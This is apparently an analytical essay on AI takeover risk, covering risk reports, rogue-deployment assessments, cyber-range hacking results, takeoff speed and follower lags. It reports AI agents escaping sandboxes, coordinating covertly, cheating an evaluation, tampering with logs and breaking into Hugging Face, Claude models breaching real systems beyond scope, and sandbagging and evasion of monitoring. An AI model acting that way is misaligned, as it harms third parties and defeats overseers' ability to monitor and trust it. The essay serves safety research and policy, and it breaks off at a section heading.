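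In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to 15 July, raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

In its August report, Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It had examined such capabilities in April, when its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for reasoning that observers can't read, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. Anthropic also argues in the August report that a model is very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone noticing. It considers safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive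 and unknown. By Anthropic's own account, then, its safeguards are least dependable against the kind of system that would attempt a takeover. In that case, its argument depends on the model being bad at stealth, or on no such model existing.

Some of the tests can also no longer support an inability argument, because they don't show anything the model can't do. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, with models now scoring near the top.

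In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since it used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

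METR had far more access for a companion review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### When weakness no longer protects

The October verdict means that Anthropic's other protections have not yet had to bear much weight. A small calculation with invented figures shows what happens when they do. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is misaligned throughout, a 10% chance that it could act covertly, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it if it did. The chance of a successful act is then

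0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the next model can certainly act covertly, the chance rises to 1%, even with the same goals and safeguards. The safeguards would probably also fail more often, because many of them depend on someone noticing bad behaviour. If they fail 80% of the time, the chance is 1.6%, sixteen times the original figure.

A developer in that position has to show that the model is aligned or that the safeguards would hold against it. According to METR, Anthropic had not yet done either to a high standard. The developer could also try to keep the model too weak in practice by restricting its access, running fewer copies or helping outsiders strengthen their defences. Otherwise, it has to withhold the model.

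The evidence also goes out of date while people are checking it. When METR published its November review, the models it covered were nearly four months old. This delay matters a great deal for an argument that AI systems are safe because they are weak, but little for one based on alignment methods that carry over from model to model.

### Unauthorised deployments inside AI companies

A misaligned model would first have to get past its own developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside AI companies could do so. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR also drew on its own evaluations and on a recent red-teaming exercise, in which people play the attacker, that came from a separate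 collaboration with Anthropic. The evaluations included eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight.

METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, since all three may have been present. But the agents lacked the ability to make such deployments "highly robust" against security and monitoring. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to rise substantially within months.

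METR called such deployments plausible but did not find that any existed. An agent could start one with a small advantage over one company's routine monitoring, on one occasion, but to make it robust the agent would need an advantage over the same company once its staff were looking. Even a robust deployment would fall short of the headquarters Karnofsky describes, which has servers that humans cannot switch off, because a developer that knew roughly what was happening could still shut down whole clusters. That headquarters is itself only the start of his route to a takeover. Based on METR's finding, agents in early 2026 might have had the upper hand over an inattentive company, but not over an alert one, let alone the rest of civilization.

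If the arrangement distorted the published findings, it probably made them look more favorable. Any company could have quietly left the pilot before approving the use of its information, and companies could redact details. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. However, it kept the right to publish without the companies' approval, which earlier arrangements had not always allowed.

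### Breaking into a hardened network

Hacking is the most clearly measured ability, and it has risen fastest on the tests of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and tells models to attack them without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range so far. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre on the design and gave the range stronger controls than earlier ones. It did not plant a way in, so the models had to find one.

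| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Completed 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts, with 22 steps on average |
| Zero Energy (hardened, no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished in every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished in all 12 runs |

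AISI reported the Mythos Preview result in April, when no other model had finished even the easier range. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence, but the model may still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty.

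AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so, as Thesis9 rightly stresses, the result does not show that anyone using the public version could break into a real company. The result without safeguards is still more useful for judging the capability margin, because a misaligned model inside its developer may face none of the public version's restrictions.

Two other conditions favoured the models. A set-up error gave them more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. AISI had said that its earlier ranges also carried no penalty for setting off alerts, so stealth brought no benefit. Real defenders could change the odds a lot. If a security team had a 10% chance of catching an intruder in each hour, an attack as long as the quickest run would go uncaught about 57% of the time. With a 30% chance each hour, that would fall to about 15%. A model that expected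 defenders might take more care, which would lower its chance of being caught each hour but probably make the attack longer.

Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports success rates on challenges involving real software and hardware. The rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and the rate on easy ones rose from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class. OpenAI defines "Critical" cyber ability partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and AISI says the Zero Energy result supports the rating. But Irregular's results suggest that the best-protected targets could still resist Astra, at least at the level of effort Irregular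 tested.

Zero Energy is good evidence that a leading model has a positive margin over the standing defences of one fairly well-secured organisation. What this implies for the rest of civilization depends largely on the price of an attack. At $168 a run, attacking 10,000 similar networks would cost about $1.7 million, so the cost of skilled labour no longer protects most organisations. An attacker that can afford to try every organisation can also find and defeat the weakest, and Lanchester's square law shows why it helps to fight opponents one at a time.

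But 10,000 break-ins would not stay secret. Victims would disconnect machines and repair the flaws they shared, and governments would look for the servers behind the attack. Defenders can also use their own models to test their networks before an attacker does. A cyber range measures none of these responses, and the exercise ends once the intruder controls the network. A takeover would also require turning stolen access into lasting control of power supplies, armed forces and the like. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the National Cyber Security Centre treated the result as a reason for organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That advice is sensible because civilization has not already lost and organisations can still improve their defences.

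### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

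OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from one another and the outside world. About 1,200 of them used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours they had a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the evaluation they were taking, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. They then spent days researching how to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

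The agents overcame the defences of two organisations, since they had to escape OpenAI's isolation before they could break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's failure is more worrying because a developer is supposed to be the best-placed defender against its own models, as it controls their computers and can read their reasoning. OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the attack, so the systems responsible were weaker than the ones that later solved Zero Energy.

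The incident also bears on Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AI systems would work together. Here hundreds did, without anyone telling them to, and they divided up a research problem over several days. They shared a goal because the evaluation gave them all similar tasks. About 500 agents on the board took no part in the attack, so even a common task did not lead all of them to act together.

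The agents showed much less capability against civilization as a whole. They ran on OpenAI's machines at OpenAI's expense, so they had not secured resources of their own. They were also not running without permission, as in METR's sense of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them and only their activities were unauthorised. Agents that wanted lasting power and understood their position would have had good reason not to attack a well-known company just for a better score. The agents' rashness supports titotal's expectation that some systems will act long before they are ready, but it is not evidence about patient systems.

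One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. OpenAI disclosed the failure on 21 July, and Anthropic responded two days later by starting to search its own records for anything similar. In September, METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

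### Anthropic's test incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases, found in a search by Anthropic, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

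Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company had earlier told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and that it later walked the letter back. Both descriptions are partly right. The models pursued a target that people had set, so they did not show the lasting goals of their own that a takeover requires. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain why a model would keep going when the evidence suggested that the victims were real. A follow-up letter from US Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's admission that Mythos 5 correctly saw that its upload would be a real attack if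 its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

In a separate case, AISI gave Mythos 5 a challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, which was its usual practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer leaves access on by default.

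These incidents add little to Zero Energy as evidence of skill, but they show more about how long a developer can overlook what its models are doing. Casar's office complained in its letter that an incident in April went undetected for about three months. Anthropic didn't find an earlier incident, from January, until August, because its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts left out a set from runs that also had internet access. Delays this long would have given a misaligned model a few months inside the company before anyone looked.

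Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This suggests that reckless break-ins were rare, but it is weaker evidence about subtler behaviour, since one Claude model may miss what another has hidden or fail to see anything wrong with it. Recovering four known cases is also a small test of the search, because a method that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

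None of the incidents shows a margin over civilization. In each, a model broke into an outside system but did nothing further of consequence, because it had no plan for the access beyond finishing its task. People who doubt that takeover is near can fairly cite this. People who are alarmed can reply that the models lacked a motive, and that a lack of motive doesn't make the capability margin negative. They are right about the access the models gained, but this doesn't show that a model with a motive could have kept that access once people noticed.

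### Hidden ability and awareness of tests

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may be weak, it may have poor tools, or it may be strong and deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Every inability argument relies on failures, which are less trustworthy evidence than successes.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and a test that any able model would pass if it tried. If able models never sandbag, a failure rules the ability out. If they sandbag half the time, the chance that the model has the ability after a failure is

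(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%

In that case, the test only cuts the original 20% by about half. Repeating the test helps little if a model that hides its ability once will hide it every time.

Anthropic argued in its pilot report that sandbagging would have few strategic uses, because a model that seems unreliable gets less use and fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, arguing that a misaligned model might want to hide its high capabilities, or to mislead researchers about the longer trend while it waited for a better opportunity. Anthropic also argued that its heavy training for reliable performance would make sandbagging difficult. METR replied that this depended on which tasks the training covered, since training on short tasks would not stop a model from holding back on long ones.

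A model's awareness of being tested distorts measurements of its behaviour in a similar way. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would lead its developer to underestimate its willingness to cause harm. Developers can also overestimate this willingness. In the Anthropic incidents, the models acted on the belief that nothing was real, so they may have been readier to attack than if they had been certain that the victims were real. Nobody can settle this from the transcripts alone, because a model's stated belief that it is in a simulation could also be an excuse.

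Evaluation scores can make an AI system seem safer or more dangerous than it is. The agents in the Hugging Face case had a cheat that worked throughout their evaluation, so a high score could have overstated their skill at the assigned tasks. It also would not have measured the skill they used to cheat.

Reading a model's chain of thought is the obvious way to check for sandbagging, but training can make this check unreliable. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. METR raised this concern about Opus 4 in 2025. A year later, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August assessment, Mowshowitz highlighted the company's disclosures that it had exposed its models' reasoning to such grading pressure and about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic acknowledges in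 the assessment that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that awareness of evaluations might be more common. The first possibility is more serious because METR agreed with the "low" rating mainly on the grounds that the models' capabilities were limited.

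## How the speed of AI progress widens or narrows the gap

The faster AI progresses, the sooner a finding that existing models are too weak to cause a catastrophe goes out of date. But a misaligned system's opponents also improve, because rival developers build better models and defenders start using them. How far ahead the system ends up depends on how fast the most capable models improve and how long others take to match them.

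If ability on some measure doubles every d months and followers trail by a lag of L months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

lead = 2^(L/d)

| Follower lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

A six-month lag hardly matters when AI progress is slow, but it creates an enormous gap when progress is fast. Halving the time capability takes to double squares the ratio of the leader's capability to the followers', and so does doubling the lag. A government that wants a smaller gap can therefore slow the leader or help the followers.

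### Why a ratio on one measure is not a ratio of power

A developer can be many times ahead on one measure without being that many times as powerful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the best models were improving as if developers trained them with over 30 times more computing power each year. At that rate, a six-month lead is equivalent to training with about 5.5 times more computing power. By the same measure, a factor of roughly ten million separated GPT-2, a barely coherent language model from 2019, from GPT-4 four years later. Measured in doublings, the six-month lead covers only about a tenth of that distance.

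A small ratio between the leader's and the follower's capabilities can also matter a great deal if only the leader is above some threshold. Mythos Preview's average on AISI's easier cyber range was only modestly higher than Opus 4.6's, but at first it was the only model that could finish the range.

### What sets the speed of the frontier

AI companies are trying to shorten the doubling time by having AI do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop the companies hope for, in which AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce produces better AI systems, and those add to the workforce again. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the loop ran on better software alone,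 with no new chips, it could compress years of progress into months. Researchers call this a software-driven intelligence explosion.

Diminishing returns work against the loop, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Economists summarise the balance in a number r, which is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. In the simplest model, AI does all the research and the amount of research grows in step with the software's efficiency. The pace of progress then changes by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r) with every doubling:

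| r | Change in pace per doubling | Pace after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% slower | 0.2 times the original |
| 1 | None | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 12% faster | 3 times the original |
| 1.9 | 39% faster | 27 times the original |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r, based on historical data, of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress would then take about five weeks. The uncertainty is large, and the table shows how much it affects the result. The simple model also can't hold indefinitely, because any r above 1 implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time.

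Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought tried to allow for such limits in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

Experiments may be the tightest constraint on the speed of AI progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not add chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If small experiments predict large ones well enough, the constraint is much weaker. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to tell which is true. Training runs, which can take three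 months or more, also set a minimum time between generations of models unless developers keep improving one model after its main training.

Tasks that only people can do also limit the speed of AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a formal condition for an explosion. In its model, research capacity ultimately grows at the slower of two rates: the rate at which technical progress makes existing chips more productive, and the rate at which AI takes over tasks that still need humans. A company could therefore make its models a thousand times cheaper to run without causing an explosion, because they would spend their time waiting for human decisions.

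### TasteVal

The best new evidence on experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested the part of "research taste" that consists of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It set eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent ran it on a single H100 chip, with up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Twenty-four human experts ran their experiments through the same agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard.

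Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level 2.3 times as efficiently, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since. But a second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of how much chip time it took, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

With a six-month lag, the leader is ahead by a factor of 4 on the first measure and 1.3 on the second, even though both figures come from the same models doing the same tasks. A developer short of chips would care more about the first measure, because doubling efficiency helps as much as halving the time each experiment takes. The second is more relevant to anyone worried about AI systems producing discoveries that followers cannot match.

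The tasks also make the models look better than they are. Scoring was quick and clear, which it seldom is in frontier research, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component. They didn't test how well the models choose which problem to work on, which may be the harder half of research taste. On the other hand, an Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, so the model might have done considerably better with an equal budget.

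Jaffe and Sherburn then put their three-month trend into other people's forecasting models. In the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance that better taste alone would make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because they depend on the trend continuing and on the unmeasured parts of taste improving just as quickly. In a second model, from economists, progress sustained itself over most of the plausible range if AI did all the research, but only in the upper half of that range if a third of research spending still went to people, so the last stretch of automation may matter more than all the automation before it.

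Competition also affects how fast companies choose to go. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three racing companies that get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts in 18 months. With a common limit on the computing power each puts into research, they take 69 months. If only one company slowed to the agreed level, the other two would cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The inputs are illustrative, but the result gives a reason to doubt that one cautious company can slow frontier AI progress much.

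### How far behind the followers are

Among the leading American companies, released models trail the best one by only weeks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026. Three weeks later it ranked a newer Google model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The gap to China is longer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates it at 4 to 8 months, and Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in late 2025.

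A follower that trails by six months would still need more than six months to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why with a simple model. The follower advances through its own research at speed a, and by picking up what the leader has already found, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

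T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

There is less left to copy as the gap closes, so the last part takes longest to close. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up with the United States if the latter stopped advancing. Using that estimate, Gan calculates that if China is now six months behind, it gets about 80% of its progress from the leader. The share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month one. These shares come from a formula applied to two judgements, the catch-up time and the current lag, and nobody has measured them directly.

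The formula also shows how much restrictions could delay catch-up. With a six-month lag and a one-year catch-up time, halving the follower's own research speed would lengthen the catch-up to about 16 months. Halving what it picks up from the leader would have about the same effect, and doing both would lengthen it to 24 months.

### What shortens or lengthens the lag

Publishing a model or its methods is the most open way to shorten the lag. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model of the race they would have no competitive reason to hurry. But actual releases come late and leave things out. Releasing a model also gives defenders better tools, though if the model is misaligned, its release mostly increases the number of copies they have to deal with.

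Followers can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, even if they can only query it. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from this technique, called distillation, and from algorithms discovered in America. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that catching up may also be easier than leading if each further advance needs disproportionately more computing power and data.

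Theft can cut the lag to almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the major companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, but stopping the best-resourced state operations requires level 5. A RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) found that companies may be unable to prevent such theft without government help. The thief still needs chips and skilled staff to run and improve the model. A stolen copy of a misaligned model doesn't help counter the original, because it has the same goals, so theft narrows the gap between countries but not necessarily the gap between the misaligned system and its opponents.

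Export controls lengthen the lag by slowing followers' own research. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas data centres entirely. Export controls therefore protect a national lead, but if the leading country's best system turned out to be misaligned, there would be fewer strong models elsewhere to counter it.

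If a company keeps a strong model to itself, everyone else takes longer to catch up, because they cannot query it, copy it or practise defending against it. Chan and colleagues point out that such a company could automate much of its research before anyone outside knew.

### Whether gradual progress keeps the gap small

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, many people will be using slightly weaker ones. He counted takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If takeoff is slow, a misaligned system would face people whose AI was nearly as capable, assuming their AI sided with them.

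*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a takeoff that is slow in calendar time can still be fast relative to the lags between competitors. If research everywhere runs ten times as fast, a one-year lead equals ten years of progress at the old speed. Kokotajlo later wrote that a key argument in the post was flawed and published an improved version. The arithmetic still holds if the lag stays the same length while progress speeds up.

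The dispute is over how much the lag shrinks when progress speeds up. If the doubling time falls from twelve months to three and the lag stays at six months, the lead grows from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 4. If AI also helps followers catch up four times as fast, the lag falls to six weeks and the lead stays at 1.4. AI would shorten some parts of the lag, such as the time it takes to understand a rival's method and rewrite the code, but not others, such as the time it takes to build a power station or get a shipment of chips. I expect the lag to shrink, but by less than the doubling time.

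Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage at any particular moment. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Dominance may require a lead of many levels, say level 30 against level 15, whereas people who want their country to race for powerful AI tend to assume that a one-level lead will be enough at some point. Military strength may also depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a smarter AI can't supply overnight.

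Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument weakens as progress accelerates. A six-month lead is worth one level if each level takes six months, but 13 levels if each takes two weeks. They respond that an intelligence explosion would make it harder for any human group to stay in control of the leading system, so no country could count on dominating the others. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't make takeover less of a concern, because the worry there is that humans lose control of the leading system.

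Forecasts of takeoff, the period from automated coding to AI that beats top experts, vary too much to settle how large the gap would be. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. A six-month lag is between a third and two thirds of the median takeoff, but only about 3% of a 15.5-year takeoff.

### The AI Futures Project's worked example

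In a worked example of a fast takeoff, AI Futures Project assumes that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to dominating top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75%. It also considers a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is running and the government sets a limit. Under that regime, the chance falls to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three leading companies, that 40% works out at roughly 1% per company per month.

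The project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. They are the judgements of a group that takes the risk of AI takeover very seriously, and citing them as measurements would be a mistake. Gan chose the widely repeated six-month follower lag as the midpoint of the project's range of 4 to 8 months.

Gan's attempt to model the example shows how much it depends on assumptions about safety research. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 40% only if each month of safety research reduces all later danger by about 8%. No one knows whether safety research works that well, or whether its benefits carry over to much stronger systems. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%, which falls to 10% if the regime works equally well. That result still supports the regime, but a government weighing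 its cost would see a much smaller benefit.

Gan's model also shows when a lag becomes dangerous. It measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. Progress accelerates, so the leader needs about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway. At the start, a six-month lag is a gap of about 6% of the scale. By the same equations, a follower still six months behind when the leader finished would be only 29% of the way along, a gap of 71%. A country whose rival stayed six months ahead could therefore wrongly conclude that nothing was changing.

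### Defenders' lag

Defenders have their own lag, from when an attacker could first use a new ability to when their protection against it is working. This lag can be long even if no developer trails the frontier, because a good model does not protect a hospital that hasn't installed it.

In October 2026 two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, tested this. Security researchers found the flaws first, in audits using OpenAI and Google models, and PHP shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. But word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers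 that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, although SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

The defenders had a head start and AI at least as good as the attackers', but they still had to take websites offline because a fix protects a site only once someone installs it. If half of the remaining sites installed the fix every ten days, to use an invented rate, 71% would still be exposed on the fifth day, when working attacks already existed. The outcome was fairly good, partly because people could gain time by taking sites offline. A misaligned system that found such a flaw itself would give defenders no notice.

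Software is also one of the easier cases, because AI can write a fix as fast as it can find a flaw. Chan and colleagues contrast it with biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Governments respond even more slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares technology advancing ten times faster to everyone being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

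Developers can shorten the defenders' lag by giving them a new model before anyone else. If ability doubles every three months, defenders who are three months late face attackers with twice their ability. Two months of early access would cut the lag to one month and the attackers' advantage to 1.26 times. Early access would not speed up slow installation, and it helps against a misaligned model only if the defenders don't rely on that same model to protect them.

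### The proposed waiting period

Another approach is to hold the frontier back while others catch up. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow capability growth so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes that after training a new frontier model, a company wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

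The waiting period would delay superintelligence less than it might seem to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his first essay, Amodei had written of gaining a year or two.

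Four months could still matter to defenders if they had the new model during the wait. But the proposal restricts only a company's use of the model in its own research. A company that kept the model to itself for 60 days and then used it to develop the next one would slow frontier progress a little without shortening the defenders' lag. A better version would pair the wait with early access for the people who protect software, power supplies and hospitals.

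Critics think the wait is either far too short or counterproductive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in August to having any AI regulator. He warned that queues for testing and approval would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" (Fortune, 2026).

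Gan's model of a leader and a follower gives some support to Sacks's worry. The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter rule similar to the waiting period, under which companies could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. When Gan simulates a rule that makes the leader use older models for research while the follower is unrestricted, the leader becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the overall chance of one rises. The rule slows the leader most near the end of takeoff, which lets a less careful follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous. Limits on the share of computing power used for research spread the delay more evenly, and measures that slow the follower's own research or its copying give the leader more time to be careful.

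## Whether other AI systems would defend humanity or join the takeover

When a rival developer catches up with the leading AI system, that system's capability margin shrinks only if the rival's AI would oppose it. Suppose a misaligned system is slightly more capable than each of three rivals. It faces nearly three times its own strength if all three resist, but if they all share its aims, people face four misaligned systems of similar capability, and the first one's slight lead hardly matters.

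Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, which differ in how many AI systems have to act and whether they have to work together.

| Kind | Example | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral: one system could win without help from any other | A system secretly improves itself until it can defeat every government and every other AI | Keep the rest of civilization strong relative to each single system |
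| Coordination: a group could win by working together | The systems that run a country's cyber-defences and armed forces agree to stop obeying people | Keep the systems from communicating, and depend less on them for defence |
| Short-term correlation: many systems seek power at about the same time, without coordinating | Several systems escape from different developers within days, and people can't deal with them all | Be able to survive many failures at once |
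| Long-term correlation: the same, over a longer period | One system escapes and spreads through server farms, another does so elsewhere six months later, and people never regain full control | Catch and correct each failure before the next |

Carlsmith thinks short-term correlation is harder to avoid than coordination, because keeping the systems apart doesn't prevent it. A war or natural disaster could make a takeover attempt more promising for many of them at once. A visible attempt by one system could do the same, since the others might share in its victory if they joined, or face tighter controls if it lost.

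### When the defenders could win together

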